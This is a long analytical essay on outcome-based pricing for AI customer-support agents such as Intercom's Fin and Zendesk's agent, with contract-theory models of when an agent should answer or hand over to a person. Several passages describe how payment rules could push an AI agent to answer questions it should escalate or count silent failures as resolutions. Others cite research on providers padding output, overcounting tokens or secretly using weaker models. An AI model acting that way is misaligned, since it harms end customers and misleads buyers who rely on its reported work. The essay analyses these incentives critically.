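Difficulty agreeing on an outcome seems to deter more buyers than unpredictable bills do. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* cites an Andreessen Horowitz survey in which 47% of buyers struggled to define clear, measurable outcomes and 36% worried about predicting costs. HFS Research likewise blames measurement for the gap between its 76% and 5% figures. One HFS interviewee who was open to outcome pricing said the key was a transparent way to check whether the supplier had achieved the outcome.

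Contracts tied to revenue or savings are the hardest to agree on. In guidance quoted by PYMNTS, Stripe warns that a successful result could come from "product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality", and that customers may dispute the vendor's claim to have caused it. Wilkinson (2026), in *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*, advises buyers to settle baselines, attribution rules, exclusions and quality thresholds before they sign.

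Buyers' pricing preferences seem to depend on company size. Kirkpatrick finds that small and very large companies are both moving towards outcome pricing for AI, while those in between are keeping add-on fees and consumption pricing. He says a small company can't afford a fixed AI bill in a slow quarter, while a very large one has the bargaining power to demand outcome terms and the staff to audit them.

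Bills can also rise as automation succeeds. Chris Donato, Zendesk's president, told CIO Dive that customers may pay less at first than they did for seats, but the company expects their spending to grow as they automate more. Wilkinson warns that success could cost more than traditional software if the buyer doesn't set limits.

A rising bill can still be a good deal. If the agent in the earlier example improves from 60% to 90%, the vendor's bill grows by $2,970 a month, while the buyer saves $30,000 of staff time at $10 a ticket. But a manager whose budget covers software and not wages will see only the higher bill.

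### Results, risk or a predictable bill?

A buyer who says it wants to "pay for outcomes" could mean that it wants the agent to finish work, however that work is billed, that it wants the vendor to bear the cost of failures, or that it wants to know in advance what it will spend. Outcome pricing makes the vendor bear the cost of failures, but it can make spending harder to predict. Suppose the buyer expects between 8,000 and 12,000 conversations next month and a resolution rate of 40% to 70%. At $2 per conversation, the highest possible bill is 1.5 times the lowest ($24,000 against $16,000). At $0.99 per resolution, it is 2.6 times the lowest ($8,316 against $3,168), although every bill in that range is lower than any bill under per-conversation pricing.

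Demand for finished work is common and doesn't depend on outcome pricing. Agentforce customers are using far more credits each quarter, even though a failed action costs as much as a successful one.

Several sources suggest that buyers want predictable costs. Bain found that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing sell capacity, and buyers in the August survey ranked per-seat pricing first for AI. Robin Washington, Salesforce's finance chief, told investors that customers care most about "predictability and flexibility". Activant Capital quotes SAP's finance chief as saying that buyers "rave about consumption in theory" and then ask for something more predictable. In services, Forrester's *The State Of Services, 2025* (2025) found that 45% of decision-makers planned in 2024 to expand performance-based pricing, while 46% planned to sign more fixed-price contracts.

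Some of this evidence reflects what vendors want. A vendor selling capacity keeps the money for whatever the buyer doesn't use, so it would favour capacity contracts even if buyers were indifferent. The surveys of buyers don't have this problem, but their results are the least stable.

Demand for risk transfer is harder to judge, because low adoption could mean that buyers don't care much about it or that they can't agree on what to measure. Outcome pricing has spread furthest in customer support, where results are easier to count, which suggests that difficulties with measurement hold it back elsewhere. Yet support buyers also ask for annual buckets, spending caps and fixed budgets, so avoiding the cost of failures is evidently not enough for them.

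Customers' spending plans do not show that buyers reward vendors for taking the risk. Kirkpatrick compares vendors by the share of surveyed customers who plan to spend more minus the share who plan to spend less. In July 2026, Zendesk scored −1.7%, compared with +19.0% for Salesforce and +42.8% for ServiceNow, which both mix several pricing meters. Intercom's score went from −29.2% to +21.3% to −11.1% within a year, with fewer than 50 responses each time. Kirkpatrick cautions that these scores cover each company's whole business and can't isolate the effect of pricing.

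On balance, the evidence suggests that buyers most commonly want predictable costs. Fewer want to transfer risk to the vendor, and they want this most for products they do not yet trust. A contract can do both if it charges only for results and caps the total. Fin's hard limits and Zendesk's outcome budgets already work roughly this way.

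## What does payment per outcome reward the vendor for?

Payment per outcome rewards a vendor for getting more conversations counted as resolved and for spending little on each one. This is close to what the buyer wants if the count is accurate. But if a customer's silence counts as success, the vendor also has a reason to let its agent answer questions that a person should have handled.

### The margin on one conversation

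Suppose a vendor's agent attempts every conversation and resolves a share *r* of them. The vendor charges *p* per resolution and spends *c* on each attempt, so its average margin per conversation is

*r* × *p* − *c*

It breaks even when *r* = *c* / *p*.

At first, Intercom expected to lose 22 cents on each resolution by Fin. Eoghan McCabe, its chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* that the company expected each resolution to cost $1.21 but charged $0.99, partly because it liked the look of the number.

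The $1.21 is a cost per resolution, so it presumably includes the cost of failed attempts. According to GTMnow's *How Intercom Built a $100M AI Product with $0.99 Pricing*, Fin resolved about 27% of conversations at launch. If both figures describe the same period, each attempt cost about 33 cents (0.27 × $1.21), and Fin needed to resolve about 33% of conversations to break even at $0.99 per resolution. At 27%, it lost about 6 cents per conversation. At 67%, the rate GTMnow gives for a later date, it would have earned about 34 cents per conversation if the cost per attempt had stayed the same.

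That cost changed. Fergal Reid, who works on Fin's AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that tokens had become much cheaper but that Fin used more of them, because it was resolving more questions and harder ones. McCabe says Fin soon stopped losing money and later reached the gross margins usual for software.

If the cost of an attempt doesn't change, all the revenue from each extra percentage point of resolution rate is profit. On a million conversations, one point is 10,000 resolutions, or $9,900 at Fin's price. At the two million conversations a week that Intercom reported in 2026, a point would be worth about $1 million a year. A vendor charging per conversation would earn nothing extra from the same improvement, at least on the next bill. McCabe argues for outcome pricing on this basis, saying that a company paid for every query would have no need to get better.

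The formula also limits how much the vendor will spend on improving the product. Raising the resolution rate by one percentage point earns the vendor about a cent per conversation, so it won't spend more than that to do it. If a conversation handled by a person costs the buyer $8, the same improvement saves the buyer 8 cents per conversation. An improvement that costs 3 cents per conversation would benefit the two companies combined, but the vendor would lose about 2 cents per conversation by making it.

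A flat price has a similar effect on hard questions. Suppose a question costs 90 cents in computing and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. At $1 per resolution, the vendor loses an average of 10 cents per question, even if a correct answer would save an employee an hour. At $2.99, it would earn about $1.49. McCabe expects Intercom to eventually charge more for resolutions that save an hour or more of work, and mentions possible prices from $1.99 to $4.99.

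A vendor can raise its resolution rate in several ways. Intercom gives away its Insights product, which analyses a buyer's support conversations, because buyers who use it get more resolutions out of Fin, which helps both sides. But where a customer's silence counts as a resolution, the vendor also earns $9,900 when 10,000 end customers give up and leave.

### Should the agent answer or hand over?

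An agent that receives a question can either try to answer it or pass it to a person immediately. An example with invented numbers shows how the payment rule affects this choice.

- The agent's answer is right with probability *q*.
- Half of the end customers who get a wrong answer leave in silence. The other half ask for a person.
- A person costs the buyer $8 per conversation.
- A silent wrong answer does $40 of harm to the buyer and the end customer, for example through a missed refund or a lost sale.
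- An attempt costs the vendor $0.30, and the price of a resolution is $1.

Consider first what is best for everyone together. The $1 fee doesn't matter here, because it only moves money from the buyer to the vendor. Handing over at once costs $8. A wrong answer costs $24 on average, because it does $40 of harm half of the time and needs an $8 person the other half. Trying therefore costs

0.30 + 24 × (1 − *q*)

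This is less than $8 if 24 × (1 − *q*) is less than 7.70, so *q* must be above 1 − 7.70/24, or about 0.68. If *q* is lower, a person should take the question.

Suppose the vendor earns its dollar whenever the end customer doesn't ask for more help. It collects the fee for every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so its expected margin is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 − 0.30. Even an agent that is always wrong earns an average of 50 cents per attempt and spends 30. Handing over earns nothing, so the vendor does better by attempting an answer, whatever *q* is.

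If the vendor earns the dollar only for true resolutions, its expected margin is *q* − 0.30, so it profits from trying whenever *q* is above 0.30. This is an improvement, but the agent still answers many questions that it should hand over. At *q* = 0.5, the vendor expects to make 20 cents from an attempt that costs everyone together $12.30, compared with $8 for handing the question over.

Charging the vendor a penalty *F* of about $2.36 for each false resolution can close the gap. With the penalty, the vendor's margin is *q* − 0.30 − *F* × (1 − *q*)/2. Setting this to zero at the best threshold (0.679 before rounding) gives 0.379 = 0.160 × *F*.

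| What the vendor earns | Expected margin from trying | Trying pays when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 unless the end customer asks for more help | (1 + *q*)/2 − 0.30 | 0 |
| $1 per true resolution | *q* − 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $1 per true resolution, minus $2.36 per false one | *q* − 0.30 − 1.18 × (1 − *q*) | 0.68 |
| Best for everyone together | (not applicable) | 0.68 |

The penalty can be far smaller than the $40 of harm because the vendor's reward is also small, at $1 for work that saves the buyer $8. Because both amounts are small, the penalty corrects the decision to hand over but doesn't give the vendor enough reason to improve its agent. Raising *q* by one point over a million attempts would earn the vendor about $21,800, while saving all parties combined $240,000.

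Somebody also has to find the false resolutions. If the buyer checks a random 10% of conversations and the vendor keeps its $1 fee for the unchecked ones, the fine for each false resolution found has to rise to about $33, on top of a refund.

Paying for handovers would avoid the need to find anything. Where silence counts as a resolution, attempting an answer at the best threshold earns the vendor about 54 cents. If the buyer paid 54 cents for each immediate handover, the vendor would have no reason to attempt answers below that threshold. But it could then collect 54 cents on every conversation without answering any, so the buyer would need another way to make sure the agent did its job.

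These thresholds depend heavily on the buyer. McCabe says Intercom's own human resolutions cost $26 each, including offices and benefits, and that some companies report as little as $5. With the other numbers unchanged, an attempt by the AI is worthwhile when its probability of success is above 0.79 for the $5 company and above 0.22 for the $26 one. A vendor earning $1 per true resolution would have the AI answer above 0.30 for both, which is far too often for the $5 company and slightly too seldom for the $26 one. Payment per outcome can therefore lead to too much autonomy or too little, and too little is more likely where staff are expensive and mistakes do little damage.

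The illustration also assumes that a person needs no extra time after the agent fails. In the Alibaba experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* finds that when people took over questions the AI agent couldn't handle, service quality held up but the chats took longer. If a late handover costs $10 instead of $8, the best threshold rises only to 0.69.

### Can a vendor choose the threshold?

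The vendor receives the fee, not the AI agent, so the payment rule matters only if the vendor can influence when its agent answers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a contract creates an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same kind of rule as the illustration in *Act or Escalate?*. An agent should act if its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to a person to the cost of an error. They gave eight language models real past decisions, such as loan applications and Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had checked for toxicity, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than it escalated when the stated accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model, did so only at about 91%. Neither size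 nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

Most of the models were also overconfident, overestimating their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a threshold of 0.68 works like one of 0.58. In the illustration, an attempt with a 0.58 chance of being right costs all parties a combined $10.38, which is $2.38 more than handing over.

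DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju were able to change this behavior. GPT-5-mini initially made the right choice 65% of the time. They raised this to 87% by telling it that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and letting it reason for longer. After training on worked examples, a small Qwen model chose correctly almost every time, as long as it was given the accuracy figure. These percentages won't apply directly to support vendors, who can use stronger models and rarely have an accuracy figure for a given question. But the vendor picks the model, writes its instructions and often trains it, and each of these can change the threshold.

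Tests of language models have a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. If a right answer instead earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should guess only when it is more than 90% confident. Like a model that answers "I don't know", a vendor paid when the customer stops replying earns nothing for handing the conversation to a person.

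### Moral hazard and unmeasured work

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. One party does work that the other can't observe, and doesn't bear the full consequences of doing it badly. Contract theory calls the party who does the work the agent and the party who pays the principal. Here, "agent" means the vendor, not its software.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyses a worker whose effort combines with luck to produce a result. The client can't see the effort, so it can't pay for it directly. It has to pay according to the result, which makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. One example is a repairman who earns more the longer a machine runs before breaking down. With the numbers Holmstrom uses, even the best contract gets half the effort the client would want if it could see the effort.

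The loss in that model comes from the worker's dislike of risk. If the worker didn't mind risk, they could take on all of it and the loss would disappear. A vendor with thousands of buyers is fairly close to that position, since one buyer's bad month hardly affects it. In the illustration, the buyer could pay $8 for each conversation that needs no person and charge $40 for each false resolution. The vendor's margin from trying would then be 24 × *q* − 16.30, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.68, and the vendor would receive the full value of any improvement. The vendor could pay the buyer a fixed sum for the contract so that both came out ahead. This arrangement fails in practice mainly because the two companies can't reliably count false resolutions, which suggests that measurement is a bigger obstacle than risk.

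Holmstrom also proves that any extra information about the worker's effort, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. This supports using spot checks, satisfaction surveys and records of repeat calls, though all are noisy. The proof gives less support for using a signal that the vendor can manipulate, such as a score from its own language model.

The paper's section on accident insurance applies to the buyer. An insurer can't see how carefully a customer drives, so the best policy includes a deductible. Outcome pricing insures the buyer against the agent's failures, some of which are caused by the buyer's own out-of-date help pages. But the buyer already has a large deductible, because it pays $8 for its staff to step in whenever the agent fails and an end customer asks for a person.

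Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extend the theory to jobs with several parts. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the test covers. The paper shows that the critics can be right, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best even when one part of the job can be measured well. The harder it is to measure the other parts, the weaker the reward for the measured part should be.

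A support vendor has a similar choice about what its engineers work on. They can raise the resolution rate, which the vendor is paid for, or they can find the end customers who left with a wrong answer. The unmeasured work earns nothing in the teaching example, but in support it can reduce the vendor's revenue. If the contract counts a customer's silence as a resolution, a team that turns 10,000 false resolutions into prompt handovers costs the vendor $9,900.

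Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides weaker incentives. One is to restrict what the worker may do, which they describe as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. A buyer does this when it requires its AI agent to hand all injury complaints to a human. The other is to separate easily measured tasks from the rest and assign the two groups to different people. A buyer could pay per resolution for parcel enquiries, which it can check against delivery records, and leave warranty disputes to salaried staff. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how this research moved from narrow models of pay for performance to ones in which firms rely heavily on nonfinancial tools.

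### The opposite problem under token billing

A vendor that charges by the token earns more from a longer answer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* adds that such a vendor may overthink easy problems or save money by secretly using a weaker model.

A vendor that charges by the token may even be able to charge more for the same text, because a word can break into tokens in several ways (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*). A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and the vendor could bill it as four. The user sees only the word and can't prove that the count is wrong. The researchers wrote a program that finds plausible longer counts, and the overcharge exceeded the cost of running it. They show that charging by the character removes the motive to misreport tokens, although a vendor could still raise the bill by generating a longer answer.

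*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could pad its output. All five made the output substantially longer but left it about as useful. The paper also suggests that users can check for padding by asking for a longer answer and seeing how much it grows, since an already padded answer grows less. Both papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but they aren't evidence that any provider does it.

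*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies reasoning that the user pays for but never sees. A provider that charges for this reasoning may do too much of it. Under a fixed price, extra reasoning only adds to the provider's costs, so it may do too little. Which is worse depends on how much the user values a correct answer. If more reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points and costs 2 cents, with no change in errors or waiting time, it is worth doing for anyone who values a correct answer at more than 40 cents (0.02/0.05). Feng and Stiller had prices for three models, and in every setup they measured, the metered bill grew faster than the computing cost as the provider generated more.

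Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model set its own thinking time and making medium the default effort level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as a real case of a provider saving effort to raise its profit. But the changes also made answers faster, which many users presumably wanted, so the case is weak evidence for their interpretation.

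In formal models, payment by result generally restores only part of the vendor's effort. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the vendor receives a share α of the value it produces and secretly chooses which LLM to use and how many tokens to generate. Below a minimum share τ, it does no work. Above τ, quality reaches a fraction 1 − τ/α of the best the LLM can do, and at a high enough share the vendor may switch to a stronger LLM. If only one LLM is available, the buyer does best by offering a share equal to the square root of τ. If τ is 4%, for example, the buyer offers 20% and gets 80% of the LLM's best quality. Giving the vendor all the value would raise quality to 96% but leave the buyer with nothing. A sensible buyer therefore accepts less than full effort even when it can measure quality perfectly.

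*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers outcomes that cost money to measure. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a buyer wants the provider to use the strongest of three older OpenAI models but can't see which one it used. The buyer can see the length of an answer for free and can pay for a closer inspection. Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for each good one. The buyer does 14% better than under the best simpler contract, and the paper finds that providers can gain from such contracts too. However, the experiment lets the provider choose only which model to run, while a real provider could also pad its answers to collect the 3 cents.

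For customer support, the useful idea is to inspect only the doubtful cases. A buyer could review the conversations where the customer stopped replying and skip those where the customer said thanks.

Most of these models cover a single task at a fixed price or share. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends the approach to subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services, where use is open-ended.

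### What each meter rewards

| Meter | What raises the vendor's profit | What the vendor has reason to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | More human users | Improvements that let the buyer cut staff |
| Tokens | Longer answers and more reasoning | Brevity |
| Output, per conversation | More conversations, each as cheap as possible | Solving the problem the first time |
| Outcome, silence counts | More conversations that end quietly | Silent failures and prompt handovers |
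| Outcome, true resolutions only | More solved problems, especially easy ones | Hard questions, and rare mistakes that do great harm |
| Outcome, whoever resolves it | Resolutions by the buyer's staff, which need little computing | The agent's own share of the work |

The last row describes Zendesk Unlimited, which costs the customer the same whether software or a person settles the issue. In the illustration, each attempt by the AI agent would cost Zendesk 30 cents and bring in no extra fee. Zendesk therefore has a reason to hand too many conversations to people, at least in the short term, and none to keep one that a person should take.

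Sierra argues that per-seat and usage fees tie a vendor to one way of working, while an outcome fee leaves it free to change the model, the agent's design or whether a person is involved. This is true if the fee doesn't depend on who did the work. Under most support contracts it does, because the vendor earns nothing when the buyer's employee finishes the conversation.

### Do vendors pay for their own failures?

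Vendors reply that outcome pricing already penalizes bad work. Sierra says that when it fails to deliver, it loses margin and customers in a way that companies charging by seat or usage do not. O'Reilly told Stripe that all of Intercom now focuses on resolution rates because the company does well only if its users do.

The reply's first point, about margin, holds for failures that the end customer reports. In the illustration, the vendor then loses the 30 cents it spent and doesn't get its dollar. But if the end customer leaves without complaining and that counts as a successful outcome, the vendor makes 70 cents on an answer that did $40 of harm. Even if a perfect check caught the failure and the vendor got no fee, it would lose only 30 cents, less than 1% of the harm.

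The risk of losing the account can be a much stronger deterrent. A vendor like Fin earns $4,940 a month after computing costs from the buyer with 10,000 monthly conversations. If the vendor otherwise expects to keep that buyer for two more years, the account is worth about $119,000. Making its agent slower to hand over to a human might add 500 false resolutions a month, worth $495. That is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the account by less than about 0.4 percentage points a month, so a vendor that expects its buyers to notice has reason to be careful.

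Many buyers won't notice, because a small shop gains little from auditing its bill, as the earlier calculation of sample sizes showed, and its customers may never explain why they stopped buying. Switching vendors can also be difficult. McCabe told the host of The Cognitive Revolution, whose company uses Intercom, that moving to a competitor would be very hard because none had anything like Insights.

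The reply is most convincing when a failure shows up in the buyer's own records. A buyer can see that a refund never went out, and the end customer has a reason to contact the buyer again. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) finds that vendors mostly offer outcome pricing where both sides can observe and audit the result. Of 52 products from leading AI companies, only Sierra's publicly used outcome pricing, and three other examples in a separate sample also came from customer service. But an auditable record may show only that a conversation met the contract's definition of an outcome, and some vendors in Gupta's examples count a customer's silence as one.

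Intercom has gone further than most vendors by offering a guarantee of up to $1 million, which, according to GTMnow, reimburses customers if Fin misses its resolution targets. This makes visible failure cost Intercom much more than a few lost fees. It also makes each extra resolution more valuable to Intercom when Fin is just short of a target, whether or not the end customer got help. A guarantee based on how many end customers contact the buyer again within 30 days would give Intercom the same financial incentive to solve their problems.

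## Has payment per outcome led vendors to give their systems more autonomy?

Vendors that charge by result have given their AI agents more autonomy since 2024, but so have vendors that charge by the seat or by usage. Payment per resolution probably explains some of the effort support vendors put into avoiding handovers to people, though in March 2026 Intercom changed its pricing so that it could charge for Fin conversations that a person finishes. Payment per resolution explains less about the other ways agents now work alone.

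A vendor can give an agent more autonomy by letting it take on more kinds of task, change things in other systems, hand fewer conversations to people, or work for longer without anyone stepping in. A flat fee per resolution rewards these unequally. The vendor earns the fee for every handover avoided, but it earns the same 99 cents for a one-line answer as for a refund that takes twenty steps.

### What changed in Fin between 2024 and 2026

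Fin began as a support agent and now does several other jobs. Intercom's *Fin 2* announced the 2024 version, which added new capabilities at the same $0.99 per resolution. Intercom's *Headlines from Pioneer 2025* (2025) presented Fin 3 and a plan for a wider "Customer Agent". By spring 2026 Fin was advertised as one agent that qualifies leads, closes sales, resolves issues and handles online shopping. Attio, which makes customer-database software, was an early user of the sales role. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Fin handled more than 1,600 conversations there and produced more than 50 qualified leads.

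Fin's permissions come mostly through Procedures, which are plain-language instructions that a buyer writes for multi-step jobs. Intercom's *Announcing major updates to Procedures and Simulations* lists data connectors, which let Fin look things up or take actions in the buyer's other systems, conditional steps, which determine, for example, whether to approve a refund, and checkpoints, where Fin pauses for approval or hands over. Since June 2026 Fin has also been able to process a refund or update a subscription during a phone call. Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* (2026) describes Fin as designed to finish the call without a transfer. The vendor supplies these abilities, but the buyer decides which systems to connect, so a vendor can't expand this kind of autonomy by itself.

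Some changes directly targeted handovers. In May 2025, Fin announced that it would remove its quick-reply buttons and make escalation part of the conversation (Fin, 2025). It said the changes would help the system "resolve more on its own" without affecting customer satisfaction. One would expect a vendor paid per resolution to make such changes. But the same update had the system check back with customers who had stopped replying, which gives dissatisfied customers another chance to ask for help, which would cancel the fee.

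Since May 2026, Fin has also been able to pause partway through a Procedure, ask an employee to approve or do something, and then continue by itself. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) gives the example of a finance manager who uses the messaging app Slack to approve a refund. The feature adds a person to the process, but it also lets Fin do everything after the approval, whereas an ordinary handover would have ended Fin's involvement.

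Operator, a second agent that helps buyers run Fin, works in the background for longer. *Fin Operator Drives 20,000 AI Support Improvements To Free Employee Capacity* (Roche, 2026) describes how it continuously assesses support conversations and recommends improvements. Operator can't apply them itself. When the company introduced it in May 2026, a company representative told VentureBeat that "nothing goes live until a human clicks apply". The rule was still in place on general release in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin's Operator AI agent goes generally available after 20,000 improvements*. Better settings would raise Fin's resolution rate and therefore the vendor's income, so a vendor that cared only about fees would have let Operator make the changes itself.

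The company announced Fin 4 on October 7, 2026. Fin's *A summit for CX leaders operating at the frontier* (2026) promises improvements to both the Customer Agent and Operator, and more ways for Fin to work with a buyer's staff. Two smaller updates that month gave buyers more control over when people step in. According to Fin (2026), a buyer's escalation rules can now interrupt a phone call even during a Procedure, and buyers can choose what happens to a conversation when nobody answers a request for approval in time.

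### Did Fin's resolution rate rise from 67% to 76%?

Fin's resolution rate is the obvious measure of how often it works without people. GTMnow put the rate at launch at about 27%, while Fin's own figure is 30%. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* reported an average of 51%, and its *From resolutions to outcomes* reported 67% on March 12, 2026. Three months later, coverage of the sale to Salesforce gave 76%.

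The 67% and the 76% aren't directly comparable. *Outgrown chatbots?*, on Fin's website, notes that the 76% covers only conversations in which Fin "had the opportunity to answer". The older formula gave lower rates because it divided resolutions by all the conversations in which Fin was active (Sher, *Update to Fin performance metrics*). The new formula leaves out "constrained" conversations, such as those in which a buyer's rule sent the customer to an employee before Fin could answer.

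Sher's example is a company with 1,000 conversations a month. Fin is active in 750 of them, has a chance to answer 500, and resolves 250. The old rate is 250/750, or 33%, and the new rate is 250/500, or 50%, for the same work.

A much smaller share of constrained conversations would be enough to raise the rate from 67% to 76%. If Fin is active in 100 conversations and resolves 67, leaving out 12 constrained ones gives 67/88, or 76%. The new formula first appeared on buyers' dashboards on June 25, ten days after Salesforce announced the deal, but the company can calculate it for conversations as far back as October 2025, so the June figure may already have used it.

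A real improvement in Fin could also account for the whole rise. In March 2026 Intercom moved nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails to Apex, a language model it had trained. VentureBeat reported company benchmarks in which Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models tested. If Fin then gained a percentage point a month, the pace ITPro cites from the company's website, it would have reached 76% by June. The published figures don't separate the effect of a better model from that of a new formula.

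| Date | Resolution rate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27% or 30% | Average at launch |
| 2024 | 51% | Average for Fin 2 |
| March 12, 2026 | 67% | Average across customers, before the new formula |
| Late March 2026 | 73.1% | Company benchmark of Apex |
| June 2026 | 76% | Average across customers, formula unclear |
| November 2026 | 76% | Only conversations Fin had a chance to answer |

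Salesforce (2026) still gave the figure as 76% when it completed the purchase on September 10, and so did Fin's website in November. If it had kept rising by one percentage point a month, it would have reached about 81% by then, so either the improvement slowed or nobody updated the number.

The better measure of autonomy is what the company calls the automation rate, the share of all conversations that Fin resolves. In Sher's example, it is 25% under both formulas. The press sometimes confuses the two rates. Quartz, for example, wrote that Fin closes 76% of "incoming support requests". The average buyer's automation rate is probably well below that, since the company reports an average of 78% for the top ten users in each industry.

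The reporting change is too small to explain the earlier rise from about 30% to 67%, although a customer's silence counted as success throughout. Fin almost certainly passes a much smaller share of its conversations to people than it did in 2023, but it is uncertain how much that share has fallen since March 2026.

### Charging for planned handoffs

Until March 12, 2026, Intercom charged nothing for Fin's work on a conversation if the buyer's own procedure required an employee to finish the job, because the conversation did not count as a resolution. Intercom gives the examples of subscription changes, billing problems and disputed transactions. Fin might collect the details, look up the account, make changes in another system and prepare everything for an employee to confirm.

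This pricing gave Intercom a reason to want buyers to stop requiring employee approval. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 billing disputes a month and requires an employee to approve each one. Intercom earns nothing, even though Fin does the preparation. If the buyer dropped the requirement and Fin resolved 700 of the disputes, Intercom would earn $693, at $0.99 per resolution.

Intercom changed its billable unit from "resolution" to "outcome", which it defines as Fin completing the action that the buyer configured it to perform. A planned handoff now costs $0.99, the same as a resolution. In the announcement, Darragh Curran, Intercom's technology chief, wrote that full automation "isn't always appropriate" and that some buyers needed a person involved because of their policies or oversight rules.

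In the example, suppose Fin now completes the preparation in 900 of the 1,000 disputes. Intercom earns $891 with the approval in place and would still earn only $693 without it. Removing the employee would therefore reduce Intercom's revenue by $198, whereas before it would have added $693. This result depends on the invented numbers, but Fin should usually succeed more often at preparing a case for approval than at settling it alone, because the end customer doesn't have to accept the result for Intercom to be paid.

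The buyer's incentive moved slightly in the opposite direction, toward dropping human approval. Suppose it costs the buyer $3 to have an employee approve a dispute that Fin has prepared. Under the old terms, dropping the approval would have saved $2.01, because the buyer would have avoided the $3 but incurred a $0.99 fee. Now the buyer pays the $0.99 either way, so dropping the approval would save the full $3. The buyer also bears the loss if Fin approves a refund it shouldn't have, so it has reason to weigh the saving against that risk.

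Oddly, the fee also depends on where the buyer writes its instruction. Intercom charges for a handoff written into a Procedure, but not for one that follows an escalation rule covering the buyer's whole account. A buyer that wants an employee to take every legal complaint can write a general rule and pay nothing, or put the same instruction into a Procedure and pay $0.99 each time. That fee is worth paying if Fin has done ten minutes of preparation, but not if it has only asked for an order number.

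### What Fin still does for free

| Why a person takes over | What the buyer pays |
|---|---|
| A Procedure reaches the handoff that the buyer built into it | $0.99 |
| Instructions for that Procedure tell Fin to hand over | $0.99 |
| The end customer asks for a person | Nothing |
| The end customer shows frustration | Nothing |
| A general escalation rule applies | Nothing |
| Fin can't answer, or the Procedure fails | Nothing |

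Most cases in which a quick handover matters to the end customer are unpaid. Intercom no longer has a financial reason to oppose an approval step that a buyer planned in advance, but it still earns more if Fin tries another answer when a conversation is going badly, as the earlier model of handovers predicts. The same terms now apply to phone calls. According to Releasebot's *Intercom Release Notes* (2026), buyers who set up Fin for calls from November 23 get two free weeks, then pay whenever it resolves a call or hands one over in a Procedure.

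Intercom's behaviour is mixed. By default, Fin escalates when a customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, and Intercom loses the fee. The company also says it optimized Apex for "knowing when not to answer", and reports that version 2.0 produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, than version 1.0. It also reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, which is more persuasive than a gain that might include customers who left without saying whether their problem was solved.

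The new performance reports are more ambiguous. They show a buyer which of its escalation rules have "constrained" Fin, so that the buyer can act on this information and raise its automation rate. This helps a buyer whose outdated rule sends simple questions to staff. But the word "constrained" also makes a sensible precaution, such as sending injury complaints to a person, look like an obstacle to performance.

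Under the new formula, though, a support manager judged on the resolution rate can be more cautious without lowering it. Adding an escalation rule used to lower the rate, but it no longer does if the rule takes effect before Fin answers.

The $1 million guarantee, however, gives the company a reason to have Fin resolve more conversations for its largest buyers. The company pays out if the resolution rate is below 65% for a buyer with more than 250,000 conversations a month. If Fin had resolved 64% of 250,000 conversations, another 2,500 resolutions would save the company $1 million, or $400 per resolution, in addition to the usual $0.99 it earns for each.

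O'Reilly's remark to Stripe that the "entire company" now works on resolution rates describes a similar pressure on Intercom's staff. A planned handoff earns a fee but doesn't count towards the resolution rate, so employees judged on that rate would still prefer Fin to finish the job. The remark is a little surprising because Fin brought in only about a quarter of the company's recurring revenue. SiliconANGLE put Fin's recurring revenue at more than $100 million in April 2026, out of $400 million for the company. The earlier estimate was $78 million from support resolutions.

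Intercom lets buyers move money from seats to resolutions, which makes it easier to shift work away from people. Fin's website lists a seat at $29 a month, so giving up one seat pays for about 29 outcomes. An employee could handle far more conversations than that, but most of the buyer's saving comes from the employee's wage, not the seat. A buyer that has cut its team also has fewer people to receive handovers, so it may be reluctant to add escalation rules. Still, Intercom was responding to buyers who already needed fewer staff, so the practice isn't evidence that Intercom pressed them to give Fin more of the work.

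### Zendesk's all-or-nothing rule

Zendesk's per-resolution plans charge only for requests the AI agent resolves without human help, as Intercom's used to. Chris Donato, Zendesk's president, told CIO Dive that when the AI agent does 90% of the work and a person does the rest, "we don't count it".

The rule is easy to check, because nobody has to decide whether the agent did 60% or 90% of a job, and it favours the buyer, who never pays for half-finished work. But the vendor earns no more when its agent prepares a complicated case perfectly than when it achieves nothing. In the example of 1,000 billing disputes with compulsory approval, Zendesk would earn nothing and, at an assumed 30 cents of computing per case, lose $300.

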